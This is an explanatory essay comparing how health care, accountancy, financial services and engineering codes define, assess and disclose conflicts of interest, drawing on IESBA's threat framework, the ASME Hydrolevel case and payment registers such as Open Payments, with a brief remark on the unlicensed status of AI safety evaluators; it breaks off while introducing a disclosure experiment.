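# Conflicts of interest in professional codes of conduct: health care, accountancy, financial services and engineering compared, and what follows for AI safety evaluators

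## What a conflict of interest is and who enforces the rules against it

A professional has a conflict of interest when someone is entitled to rely on their judgement and some other interest could bend it, whether or not it does. A surgeon who owns shares in the maker of an implant has one. So does an auditor whose sister runs the audited company's finances, a financial adviser who earns more from selling one fund than another, and an engineer who goes on holiday at a steel supplier's expense. All four sell judgement that the people who depend on it can rarely check for themselves, and their professions have codes of conduct with rules about conflicts of interest. Some rules only require the professional to disclose the interest, while others forbid it. The bodies that enforce the rules range from associations that can at most expel a member to government agencies that can end a professional's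 career.

The term "conflict of interest" is newer than the problem it describes. The first court case to use it in roughly its present sense dates from 1949, according to *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions* (Davis and Johnston, 2009), a survey of lawyers, accountants, architects and engineers written for the US Institute of Medicine. Federal legislation took up the subject in the late 1950s, and the professions' codes adopted the term in the 1970s. Black's Law Dictionary had no entry for it until 1979. Older codes used terms such as "adverse interest", "bias" and "prejudice".

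Engineers adopted the term "conflict of interest" after a scandal in the mid-1970s. A committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which writes safety standards for boilers, had sent a letter implying that a product made by a company called Hydrolevel did not meet the society's safety code. One of the volunteers behind the letter was an officer of a competitor. The ethics code of the time required engineers to be faithful agents of their clients and employers, and the volunteers had met that requirement. ASME was neither client nor employer, so no rule seemed to cover the case, though most engineers thought the conduct plainly wrong. In 1977 the body that accredits American engineering degrees, now called ABET, added the words "and shall avoid conflicts of interest" to its code, and most other engineering societies followed. ASME eventually had a $7.5 million judgment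 entered against it.

### Risk and harm

Most codes list situations that count as conflicts of interest without defining the term. On Davis and Johnston's reading, these situations all make a professional's judgement less reliable than it would otherwise be. Nobody can tell which judgements a conflict has affected, so the unaffected ones are of little use too. Because conflicts are common and even careful people cannot avoid some of them, the professions blame people mainly for failing to deal with a conflict properly, and much less for having one.

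Kevin McMunigal, an American law professor, distinguishes harm rules, which forbid the damage itself, from risk rules, which forbid situations in which damage is likely. His example, which Davis and Johnston retell, is a lawyer in a high-profile criminal case who signs a lucrative contract for a book about it. The prosecution offers a settlement that is clearly in the client's interest, but the lawyer advises her to turn it down, and a trial would greatly increase the book's sales. The lawyer breaks a harm rule by giving bad advice, so someone has to show that the advice was bad. Signing the book contract is enough to break a risk rule, even if all the lawyer's later advice is perfect.

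Conflict-of-interest rules can punish somebody who may have done no damage. McMunigal (2002), in *Comment*, a contribution to a debate on whether lawyers should go into partnership with other professionals, justifies this by the combination of risk and difficulty of proof. A lawyer's decisions involve many factors that nobody can measure precisely, and the lawyer weighs them largely in their head. A rule that requires proof of a biased decision is therefore hard to enforce, and so it deters less. The argument applies easily to other professions. A doctor choosing between two similar drugs, or an auditor deciding whether a bank has set aside enough for bad loans, usually has several defensible answers, and the one that serves their own interests may be among them.

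McMunigal concedes that risk rules also restrict people who would have resisted temptation. He replies that every risk rule does this, so anyone who thinks overbreadth is sufficient reason to scrap one would have to scrap them all, including rules that hardly anyone wants to lose. This answers the general objection, but whether a particular ban is worth having still depends on how likely the interest is to distort judgement and how bad the result would be. Davis and Johnston report that McMunigal criticises legal ethics because lawyers seldom ask how much risk is too much.

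People arguing about money in medical research often confuse having a conflict of interest with causing harm. Davis and Johnston describe one side asking for proof that a conflict caused harm in a given case, while the other cites correlations between conflicts and bad outcomes across many cases. Both can be right. The surgeon may be telling the truth when she says the shares never changed a decision, but she still has a conflict of interest. If patients do come to harm, rules on malpractice or fraud apply as well. Bribery is also a separate matter, because someone who has agreed in advance to recommend a product has already given up the independent judgement that a conflict only puts at risk.

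### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have developed the idea furthest, under the name of independence. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a model code for the profession worldwide, and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) has adopted it as its own. ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026) divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means being able to reach a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the accountant's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, makes the same distinction in older wording.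 Its *Qualifications of accountants* (2021) requires auditors to be independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance".

Because nobody can inspect a state of mind, most of the enforceable detail concerns things an outsider can verify, such as shareholdings, loans, past jobs and family ties. In that sense, independence in appearance is a risk rule. The rule has to include the word "reasonable" because a sufficiently suspicious person can see a conflict anywhere. It also applies to some innocent people. Davis and Johnston give the example of an engineer whose investments are held in a blind trust, so the engineer does not control them. The engineer may have no real conflict, but members of the public who know only about the investment are right to suspect one.

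The codes require independence only when a professional judges one party for the benefit of others. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main US association of accountants, accepts that an accountant on a company's payroll cannot appear independent of it, and asks that person only to stay objective. Nor does anyone want a family doctor to be independent of the patient.

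### Who pays and who relies

In health care the patient relies on the doctor's judgement, and the patient, an insurer or the state pays for it. Insurers and public health services have an interest in cheaper care, so they may want something different from what the patient wants. Still, there is little doubt that the doctor is meant to work for the patient, and many of the familiar conflicts come from outside the consultation, such as a speaking fee from a drug company or a part-share in the clinic that does the scans. Patients are vulnerable because they are ill. Davis and Johnston contrast them with the clients of lawyers, accountants and engineers, who are typically healthy, calm and fairly well informed. A patient in pain who learns of a conflict is unlikely to insist that the doctor get rid of it, or to use it to bargain for better terms, as a corporate client could.

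Like a patient, a saver who consults a financial adviser relies on the advice and bears the loss if it is bad. Some advisers charge the saver a fee. Others earn a commission from the company whose product they sell, which the saver generally ends up paying through the price of the product. The investment profession's ethics reflect this closeness to the client. Garner compares several codes in *The Significance of Codes of Conduct in Professional Organizations* and finds that the duty to put the client's interests first is central to the code of the CFA Institute, a worldwide association of investment professionals. The AICPA's code, by contrast, gives special weight to the auditor's independence from the client.

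In an audit, the party that pays for the work is completely separate from the people who rely on it. Since the 1930s, American law has required companies selling securities to the public to have an independent accountant certify their financial statements. Arthur Levitt (2000), then chairman of the SEC, called this arrangement a franchise granted by Congress. The company pays the auditor, but shareholders, lenders and anyone thinking of buying the shares rely on the result, and most of them will never meet the auditor.

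In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an auditor had to give the Internal Revenue Service papers that its client wanted withheld. The IRS was investigating the oil company Amerada Hess and demanded the papers in which its auditor, Arthur Young, had analysed the weak points of its tax position. Amerada told the firm not to hand them over. An appeal court had given such papers some protection, reasoning that companies would otherwise stop being frank with their auditors. The Supreme Court unanimously removed that protection. It reasoned that an auditor has to find out the facts and cannot simply take management's word, and that the auditor can withhold a clean opinion if management holds things back. The Court said the auditor owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's shareholders and creditors, and to the investing public.

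So an auditor owes the deepest loyalty to people other than the client, such as investors. A doctor who neglects a patient risks losing that patient, but an auditor who misleads investors may lose nothing until they find out, and can lose the work much sooner by annoying the company's managers. This arrangement also weakens the usual remedy of telling the client about the conflict and asking for consent. Davis and Johnston note that the AICPA allows this remedy for many accounting services but not for threats to independence in an audit, where the company's consent would be worth little because the company is not the party that needs protection.

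Engineers stand somewhere in between. An employer or client pays for a bridge and relies on its design, but the people who drive over it or are underneath it also rely on the design, and they have no contract with anyone. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public. Davis and Johnston take "the public" to mean roughly those who lack the knowledge, power or opportunity to protect themselves from what engineers do, and they compare its dependence to a patient's. One engineering failure can kill hundreds of people, more than in medicine. But the engineer's client has some reason to want what the public wants, because a bad design leaves the owner with a bad bridge, whereas a flattering audit gives managers what they wanted, at least for a while.

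### Licence and membership

A professional can belong to an association, hold a licence, or both. Losing a licence is the more serious penalty because it takes away the legal right to do the work, whereas expulsion from an association brings a loss of standing and some embarrassment.

In the United States, certified public accountants must hold a licence from a state board but need not join the AICPA. Davis and Johnston explain that the AICPA can suspend or expel a member and publish the fact, but the accountant may go on practising unless the state board also acts. In 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee audits of listed companies. It registers audit firms, sets rules for them and can bar people from such audits. The board still operates but is changing. *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*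 (Cohn, 2026) reported its chairman's plans to change how it inspects audit firms, and *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported its plan to close the office that represents investors. *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026) described a revised programme of standard-setting in October.

IESBA's code has the widest reach, but IESBA cannot punish anyone for breaking it. It relies on national bodies to adopt and enforce the code. Most of these bodies belong to the International Federation of Accountants, which has more than 180 member organisations. Adoption can be partial. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) brought its code into line with IESBA's in July 2025, but according to its *2025 code of ethics and auditor independence*, people auditing under UK standards follow a separate Ethical Standard from the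 Financial Reporting Council, the UK audit regulator. IESBA's code is also still being revised. *Now Available* (IESBA, 2025) lists changes on the use of outside experts that take effect in December 2026.

Medicine has the same division in the United States. The American Medical Association (AMA) writes the best-known code of medical ethics, but most American doctors do not belong to it, and only state medical boards can take a licence away. In Britain, one body, the General Medical Council (GMC), sets the standards for doctors, keeps the register they must be on to practise, and brings serious cases before a tribunal that can strike them off.

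In financial services, membership of a private body can be a legal requirement. US brokerage firms regulate themselves through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by the SEC. US law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, so a person whom FINRA bars can no longer work as a broker. The CFA Institute and the Certified Financial Planner Board of Standards (CFP Board) award credentials but have no comparable power, and an adviser who loses a credential can keep advising without it. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a public regulator, decides which firms may give regulated advice and can ban individuals from the industry.

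| Profession | Body | Whose conduct its rules cover | Controls the right to practise? | Heaviest penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | AMA (US) | Its members | No | Expulsion |
| | State medical boards (US) | Doctors licensed in the state | Yes | Loss of licence |
| | GMC (UK) | All registered doctors | Yes | Removal from the register, by a tribunal |
| Accountancy | IESBA (international) | Accountants whose national bodies adopt its code | No | None |
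| | AICPA (US) | Its members | No | Expulsion |
| | State accountancy boards (US) | Accountants licensed in the state | Yes | Loss of licence |
| | PCAOB (US) | Auditors of listed companies | Yes, for those audits | Bar from those audits |
| Accountancy and finance | SEC (US) | Auditors of listed companies; investment advisers | Partly: registers larger advisory firms | Bar from SEC-related accounting work or from the securities industry |
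| Financial services | FINRA (US) | Brokerage firms and their staff | Yes, for brokers | Bar from all member firms |
| | CFA Institute (international) | Members and exam candidates | No | Loss of membership and credential |
| | CFP Board (US) | Holders of its credential | No | Loss of credential |
| | FCA (UK) | Financial firms and their staff | Yes | Ban from regulated work |
| Engineering | NSPE (US) | Its members; also a model for state boards | No | Expulsion |
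| | IEEE (international) | Its members | No | Expulsion |
| | State engineering boards (US) | Engineers licensed in the state | Yes | Loss of licence |

Engineering differs from the other three fields because most American engineers have no licence that a state board could revoke. States license "professional engineers" much as they license doctors, and the NSPE wrote its code mainly for state boards to adopt. But engineers who work in large organisations can practise without a licence under the "industrial exemption". Davis and Johnston put the licensed share at about a fifth of US engineers in 2009. An engineer who offers bridge designs to the public normally needs a licence, but one who designs brakes inside a car company normally does not, even though lives depend on both.

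The only code that applies to unlicensed engineers, who are the majority, is that of whichever society they have joined. The code of the IEEE, the large society for electrical and electronic engineers, covers conflicts in one sentence, which says members should avoid "real or perceived" conflicts whenever possible and disclose the rest to those affected. This code binds only IEEE members, many of whom are physicists or computer scientists. ABET has no procedure for enforcing its code. In practice, the employer is best placed to discipline an unlicensed engineer, but the employer's deadline or budget may be the interest that threatens the engineer's judgement.

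AI safety evaluators test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and AI auditors use non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard. Other people rely on both groups' reports. Neither group needs a licence to do this work, and no common professional body writes their rules or can expel them for a breach.

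## Deciding whether a conflict exists

Of the four professions, accountancy has the most detailed method for recognising conflicts of interest, which IESBA (2025) calls the conceptual framework. The accountant identifies threats, which are circumstances that could compromise objectivity or another of the profession's basic principles, then evaluates how serious they are and deals with any that are too serious. In a paper on the proportionality of its code, IESBA (2026) stresses that the framework applies equally to all of an accountant's professional work.

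IESBA's code also contains many specific prohibitions. But nobody can define in advance every situation that creates a threat, and IESBA does not want accountants to conclude that something is allowed just because no rule forbids it.

### The five threats

IESBA sorts threats into five categories.

| Threat | How judgement could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest influences the accountant | The accountant's bonus depends on the employer's results |
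| Self-review | The accountant fails to evaluate properly some earlier work, their own or a colleague's | The accountant decides how to record a merger after writing the feasibility study that supported it |
| Advocacy | The accountant promotes a client's or employer's position so far that objectivity suffers | The accountant could improve the figures in a prospectus to get the employer cheaper financing |
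| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic or too accepting | A close relative makes decisions that affect the accounts the accountant prepares |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively | A manager threatens to dismiss the accountant over a disputed accounting principle |

One circumstance can create several threats. An auditor whose sister runs the client's finances may want her to prosper, trust her figures too readily and fear a family quarrel. The categories also make people look beyond money, which most think of first.

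The accountant then has to decide whether each threat is at an "acceptable level", using the reasonable and informed third party test. This test asks whether an imaginary third party would probably reach the same conclusions as the accountant. IESBA describes someone impartial who has enough knowledge and experience to evaluate those conclusions, but who need not be an accountant. This person weighs all the facts that the accountant knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, at the time.

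Under this definition, an accountant who avoided finding out about a shareholding cannot plead ignorance if they should have known about it. Hindsight and the suspicions of people who know nothing about the case do not count against them. The accountant also has to consider the combined effect of several threats, and any conditions that might limit them, such as outside monitoring or an effective complaints system.

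If a threat is too serious, the accountant can remove its cause (for example by selling the shares or leaving the audit team), apply a safeguard (such as having someone outside the team review the work), or decline or stop the work. The safeguard has to suit the threat. A reviewer from the same firm may well catch an error that the original team was reluctant to admit, but is less useful if the whole firm is afraid of losing the client. For some threats, IESBA accepts no safeguard. The accountant applies the third-party test again to the overall result, and has to reconsider if the facts change, for instance because two firms merge or the accountant marries.

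IESBA uses the term "conflict of interest" more narrowly, for clashes between two clients' interests or between the accountant's interests and a client's. One of its examples is an accountant who advises a client to invest in a business in which the accountant's spouse has a stake. Accountants must take reasonable steps to look for such conflicts before accepting the work. The more directly the work bears on the matter in which the interests clash, the less likely the threat is to be acceptable.

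### How the other codes word the test

The other professions' codes have much shorter tests. The GMC's *Identifying and managing conflicts of interest* (2024) is based on three principles: doctors should put patient care first when interests compete, never abuse their position for financial gain, and be open about all their interests. *Good medical practice*, the GMC's general standards, forbids doctors to let any interest "affect, or be seen to affect" how they treat or refer patients or commission services, but it does not specify whose perception counts.

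The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, offers some help in deciding whether a conflict exists. Its *Transparency and doctors with competing interests* quotes a test that the English judge Lord Denning applied to other judges in 1969: however impartial a judge may be, he should not hear a case if "right-minded persons" would think there was a real likelihood of bias. The BMA also advises doctors who are unsure whether they have a competing interest to act as if they do. The AMA's code tells American doctors never to put their own financial interests above their patients' welfare, but gives them little help in recognising when the two conflict.

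For investment professionals, the CFA Institute's *Standard VI(A) Avoid or Disclose Conflicts* (2024) covers all matters that "could reasonably be expected to impair their independence and objectivity", or to interfere with their duties to clients and employers. The word "reasonably" makes this an objective test, so a member who feels unaffected may still have a conflict. CFA Institute's (2023) draft of the revised standard would have required members to avoid conflicts when feasible, but the final wording lets them either avoid a conflict or disclose it.

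Engineering codes have the widest wording. Rule II.4.a of the NSPE code, as Davis and Johnston quoted it in 2009, requires engineers to disclose "all known or potential conflicts of interest" that could influence their judgement or appear to. Davis and Johnston find the phrase confused, since the opposite of "known" is "unknown" and the opposite of "potential" is "actual". But they think it is clearly meant to stop engineers from using "I didn't know it was a conflict" or "it was only a potential one" as an excuse. The IEEE's phrase "real or perceived" is broader still, because under it a mistaken appearance is as serious as a real conflict until the engineer has explained the facts.

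These differences can change whether a conflict exists. Suppose an engineer chooses cement from a company in which the engineer's pension fund owns a few shares. Hardly anyone could reasonably expect so small an interest to affect the engineer's judgement, so there would be no conflict under the CFA Institute's wording. But one suspicious customer could create a perceived conflict under a literal reading of the IEEE code. Davis and Johnston argue that engineers should interpret the IEEE code as if it also included the word "reasonably".

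### The Hydrolevel case

One reason for this broad wording is the Hydrolevel affair, which led to the changes in engineering codes in the late 1970s. The U.S. Supreme Court described it in detail in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). ASME's boiler code was officially advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. It required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel's version waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, since the water in a boiler surges and bubbles and a momentary dip is harmless. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an important customer, switched from McDonnell & Miller to Hydrolevel.

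John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay satisfied the code, and they worded it to get the answer no. Another McDonnell & Miller vice president sent it. As usual, ASME's staff passed the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, so Hardin answered a question he had helped to write. He avoided having to show his answer to the whole subcommittee by treating it as "unofficial".

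Hardin warned in his reply that with a time delay there was no positive assurance that the water would stay at a safe level. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it out on the society's letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen were soon telling customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. An appeal court later pointed out that the reasoning was flawed, because a device mounted high enough on the boiler could wait a little and still cut off the fuel in time.

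By the time Hydrolevel complained in 1972, James was chairman of the subcommittee, and he reported its view of the complaint to the main committee. ASME wrote back that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning paragraph that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated and decided that all its officials had acted properly. It had not discovered James's part in the original letter. His part became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had to sell all its assets except the lawsuit, and it got only salvage value for them.

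The Supreme Court held by six to three that ASME was liable under antitrust law. Five of the six justices in the majority reasoned that Hardin had acted with the society's apparent authority, so it did not matter whether he meant to benefit the society. They argued that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason to learn as little as possible about its volunteers' conduct. The dissenters replied that no procedure could protect a loose association of volunteers from a member determined to commit fraud. The majority noted that ASME had since started to publish its answers to technical questions, which had already revealed some errors. The appeal court had found the original $7.5 million award excessive and sent it back for recalculation.

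James had served his employer very well, as the ethics code of the time required. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping him on, partly for his skill at getting code-writing bodies "to 'legislate' in favor of M&M products". Davis and Johnston report that ABET added a general clause on avoiding conflicts, while the NSPE responded by adding or amending more specific rules.

IESBA's method would have identified the problem. James had an obvious self-interest threat, and anyone who knew that Hardin had helped to write the question would have doubted his answer. But neither man needed the method to see this. They planned the exchange together, so a better-worded rule alone would probably not have stopped them. The conflict might have come to light much earlier if someone else at ASME had been required to ask who was behind the letter.

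### Why people misjudge their own conflicts

Honest professionals also misjudge whether a conflict exists, and most rules rely on their judgement. *Policies on doctors' declaration of interests in medical organisations* (Tzortziou Brown, McCartney and colleagues, 2023) compared the written policies of 31 organisations, including medical colleges, regulators and parts of the National Health Service (NHS). Twenty-two were in the UK and nine were abroad. Under 29 of the policies, individuals had to judge whether an interest was a conflict. Eighteen policies recommended a low threshold for declaring interests, while three limited declarations to interests that were "relevant", "significant" or "material".

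The policies differed in many other ways. One described conflicts as rare and another as inevitable. The value at which doctors had to declare gifts and hospitality ranged from nothing to £500. Only eight policies mentioned political activities. A doctor with posts at several organisations might therefore have to declare an interest to one but not another. The researchers studied only the policy documents, not how organisations applied them. Even on paper, the task is difficult because, as Tzortziou Brown and colleagues point out, doctors have to evaluate their own interests and also guess how those interests would look to patients and the public.

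People are bad at recognising when a relationship has biased their judgement. In experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), participants with a link to an interested party made judgements that favoured it, even in private and with a clear incentive to be accurate. The researchers concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments. If auditors are like this, an auditor who approves a client's generous valuation may be sincere, and asking whether the client influenced them will get an honest answer that doesn't help to detect the bias.

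Doctors seem to have the same blind spot. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001) surveyed trainee doctors in the United States. Most said that drug companies' promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but far fewer believed this of other doctors, so some must have misjudged either themselves or their colleagues. Tzortziou Brown and colleagues also cite evidence that professionals change their practice when they have a financial conflict, and often underestimate the industry's influence on them.

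IESBA acknowledges the problem in its code, warning that conscious or unconscious bias can affect the accountant at every step, including when identifying threats. It lists several biases, including overconfidence and confirmation bias (giving more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes), and suggests training, expert advice and discussion with colleagues. The third-party test also helps, because asking what an outsider would think is better than asking oneself whether one is biased. But the accountant still has to imagine the outsider's answer, and someone who sees nothing wrong with an arrangement will easily imagine an outsider who agrees.

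A more reliable approach is to ask professionals for facts and let someone else decide whether they have a conflict. Tzortziou Brown and colleagues propose that doctors should declare interests, whether or not they think these amount to conflicts, so that a third party can judge. Davis and Johnston describe a similar model rule for American architects, who may not accept payment from two parties on one project unless everyone concerned has agreed in writing, whether or not the architect feels influenced. Architects have more discretion over investments, which they must disclose only if these are "substantial enough" to influence them, because reporting every share held by every fund they invest in would be too burdensome. This distinction seems sensible. A rule can do without self-assessment when the relevant fact is simple and uncommon, but if it covers every trivial interest, people will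 spend time on disclosures that nobody reads.

### An example: talks about a job

A professional who starts talking to a company about a job there while certifying its work has a reason to please the people they are judging, perhaps well before anyone makes an offer. This would count as a conflict in all four professions, but the codes differ about what has to happen next.

For auditors, IESBA has rules on exactly this situation. A self-interest threat exists when a member of the audit team works on the audit knowing that they will, or might, join the client one day. Audit firms must require team members to tell them when they enter employment negotiations with a client. The threat can therefore begin before the duty to report it does, for instance when an auditor has decided to apply but has not yet spoken to anyone. Once the firm knows, it can take the auditor off the team, which may eliminate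 the threat. IESBA also suggests having someone review the auditor's significant judgements as a possible safeguard, so the auditor might be able to stay. (Waiting periods after someone has changed jobs are a separate matter.)

For engineers, whether a conflict exists depends largely on who hired them. If a city employs an engineer to certify a contractor's bridge, and the engineer is discussing a job with the contractor, NSPE Rule II.4.a requires the engineer to tell the city. Another rule requires the consent of all interested parties if the new job is connected with a specific project on which the engineer has gained specialised knowledge. A job given as a reward for favours is worse. Davis and Johnston include help with finding another job among the benefits that engineers may not accept from outsiders in connection with their work.

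Now imagine that the contractor hired the engineer to certify the bridge. Rule II.4.a protects clients and employers, so the engineer must disclose the job talks to the contractor, who already knows about them. The drivers who will use the bridge may never be told. If the engineer publishes the certificate, the NSPE's rule on public statements could help, since it requires engineers who speak publicly on behalf of an interested party to reveal their own interest in the matter. The IEEE code deals with the case better. It requires members to avoid the conflict if they can, which here would mean ending the talks or handing over the certification, and otherwise to inform the "affected parties", who could include the drivers.

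An investment professional might be checking a fund's reported returns while discussing a job with the fund's manager. Standard VI(A) applies because the talks could reasonably be expected to impair the professional's independence. Under its wording, the professional can either withdraw or disclose the talks fully, prominently and in plain language, and finish the work. The standard does not call for a second reviewer, although an audit firm might.

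Doctors seldom certify companies, but a doctor might assess a private clinic for a health service that is considering buying its services. If the doctor is also discussing a post at the clinic, the GMC requires them to be open about it, declare it under local arrangements and be prepared to stay out of the decision. The BMA adds that some interests are so material that declaring them is not enough. Local forms may not ask about the talks, though. Tzortziou Brown and colleagues found three policies that asked for interests from the previous one to three years, but only one that specifically asked for future interests. That policy covered only interests "known to be going to occur" in the next 12 months, which would exclude a job still under discussion. Most of the policies included potential conflicts in their definitions, so a careful doctor would declare the talks anyway, but a doctor who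 badly wanted the job could find a reason not to declare them.

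## Disclosing a conflict

Professionals who recognise a conflict usually have to tell someone. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure takes little effort and lets everyone carry on as before. How much good it does depends largely on who receives the information. A city that learns that its engineer also works for the contractor can refuse the arrangement or hire another engineer. People who drive over the engineer's bridge may read the same fact on a public website, but they are not the engineer's client and cannot refuse the arrangement.

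### Telling a client

Under Rule II.4.b of the NSPE code, engineers may not accept payment from more than one party for work on the same project unless they have fully disclosed the circumstances and all interested parties have agreed. Rule II.4.a, on conflicts in general, requires only disclosure and leaves the client to decide what to do. Disclosure alone works best when the client can judge the risk and go elsewhere. A city's works department can usually do both, but a saver choosing an investment adviser may struggle.

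In the United States, investment advisers register with the SEC on Form ADV. Part 2 of the form is a brochure in plain English, which the firm must give new clients before or when they sign a contract. The brochure describes the firm's fees, any commissions its staff earn on products they recommend, its ties to other financial firms and any payments it makes for client referrals. It covers present arrangements, and the firm updates it every year. Serious disciplinary events stay in it for ten years.

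Few ordinary investors will read a long brochure closely. Since 2020, brokers and advisers have also had to give these investors Form CRS, a summary of at most two pages, or four if the firm is both a broker and an adviser. It includes suggested questions for clients to ask, including one about how the firm's conflicts might affect them.

The SEC said in 2019 that if an adviser has a conflict, disclosing that one "may" exist is not enough. Clients need enough detail to give informed consent, but that consent can be implicit. A client may give it by signing up after receiving the brochure, whereas an engineer needs actual agreement.

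### Telling the public

Open Payments, which covers American health care, is the largest public register of professionals' financial interests. Congress created it in 2010 through the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, has published the data since 2014. Drug and device companies report the payments, so doctors do not have to judge whether a payment creates a conflict. According to CMS's *Reporting Entities*, companies must report if they have at least one product that public insurance pays for and that needs a prescription or, for devices, prior clearance from the regulator.

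For 2026, the reporting threshold is only $13.82 per item, according to CMS's *Data Collection*. A company can leave out a $12 sandwich unless its payments to that doctor exceed $138.13 over the year, in which case it has to report all of them. Each report names the recipient and any drug or device connected with the payment.

Companies reported $14.67 billion in payments and investments for 2025, according to CMS's *Data Overview*. Research accounted for $9.50 billion, and shares and other investments held by doctors or their families for $1.25 billion. The remaining $3.92 billion was "general" payments, such as consulting fees, travel and meals. The 2024 figures that CMS (2025) published put general payments at $3.33 billion, so they were still growing after more than a decade of public disclosure. The 2025 records cover 667,898 physicians and 362,261 other practitioners, such as nurse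 practitioners and physician assistants.

Doctors can check their records before publication. In 2026 they had until 15 May (Michigan State Medical Society, *Review Open Payments Data Attributed to You by May 15th*, 2026). A doctor who thinks a record is wrong has to settle the matter with the company, because CMS does not mediate.

Britain has no equivalent law. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) runs a register called Disclosure UK. ABPI's *What is Disclosure UK?* explains that the ABPI code of practice requires companies to report to the register every year. Companies that have not signed up to the code have no such duty, and makers of medical devices have no comparable register. Aggarwal and Fell's *Disclosure UK 2025* reports that 150 companies disclosed £929.6 million for 2025. About 70 per cent of the money was for research and development, and companies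 publish those payments only as totals, without naming the recipients.

For other payments, companies name the doctor if data protection law allows. A company that relies on the doctor's consent has to withhold the name when the doctor refuses. More than 60 companies now rely instead on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not require consent. Partly for this reason, the estimated share of health professionals whose names appear has risen from under 60 per cent in the first year to 93.6 per cent.

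Even when payments are disclosed by name, their purpose may be unclear and some may be missing. University of Bath's *New policy brief recommends reforms to address conflicts of interest* describes a *BMJ* investigation, which estimated that drug companies paid NHS trusts in England £156 million between 2015 and 2022 without the public learning what the payments were for. BMJ Group's *Many trusts didn’t recognise or couldn’t verify the payments* (2024) reports that many trusts did not recognise the payments or could not verify them. Some companies had failed to report payments at all. University of Bath's *Researchers call for legislative reform to improve transparency in drug company payments* gives the example of Novo Nordisk, where the industry's own regulator saw failings in company culture as well as record-keeping.

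The British government has the power to make reporting compulsory but has decided not to use it for now. In 2020 an official review led by Baroness Cumberlege, which examined three treatments that had harmed patients, recommended that manufacturers of drugs and devices publish their payments to doctors and hospitals. When the government consulted the public in 2023, 91.6 per cent of those who answered the question supported compulsory publication, although about a tenth of the answers came from one email campaign. In December 2025 ministers announced that they would issue guidance instead (*Government response*, 2025). They argued that guidance would reach patients sooner than a law and would spare small businesses a burden.

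In April 2026 a health minister told Parliament that the guidance should appear that year and that legislation remained an option, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). At the end of June the Patient Safety Commissioner was still looking forward to working on the guidance.

Scotland has gone further by requiring staff themselves to declare their interests. Modern Scot's *NHS Scotland Orders New Disclosure System for Staff Interests* (2026) reported on standards that the Scottish Government published on 5 October. The standards cover everyone who works for the health service, including locums, independent contractors and volunteers. New staff must declare their interests, or state that they have none, within a month of starting. They have a month to report any change, and they review the declaration at least once a year. The government intends to publish the declarations of registered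 professionals and senior managers, but must first build a system to do so. Among the 31 medical organisations that Tzortziou Brown and colleagues studied, 18 had policies that provided for publishing conflicts, and three promised to keep disclosures confidential.

Medical authors disclose their interests to the journal's editor, who can reject the paper, and to readers, who can only trust it less. Many journals use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Authors first list all support for the work itself, with no time limit. They then go through a list of other interests from the past 36 months, including grants, royalties, consulting and speaking fees, travel, patents, shares and unpaid positions. They must judge which of these relate to the paper's content, but the ICMJE tells them to disclose when in doubt.

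| Disclosure | Who reports | Period covered | Who receives it | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE Rule II.4.b | Engineer | The project in question | All interested parties | Refuse consent |
| Form ADV, Part 2 | Advisory firm | Present arrangements; ten years for discipline | Clients; anyone can look it up | Choose another adviser |
| Form CRS | Broker or advisory firm | Present arrangements | Ordinary investors; anyone can look it up | Ask questions or choose another firm |
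| ICMJE form | Author | 36 months; no limit for support of the work itself | Editor, then readers | Editor can reject the paper; readers can discount it |
| Open Payments | Drug and device companies | Each calendar year | Anyone | Patients can raise it or change doctor, if they have a choice |
| Disclosure UK | Companies under the ABPI code | Each calendar year | Anyone | As for Open Payments |

### Experiments with advisers

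In the best-known experiment on disclosure, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*) asked people to estimate how much money was in jars of coins, and paid them more the closer they came. The estimators saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, but received suggestions from advisers who could examine the jars properly. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate and others when it was high. The experimenters told only some of the estimators about the incentive for high estimates.

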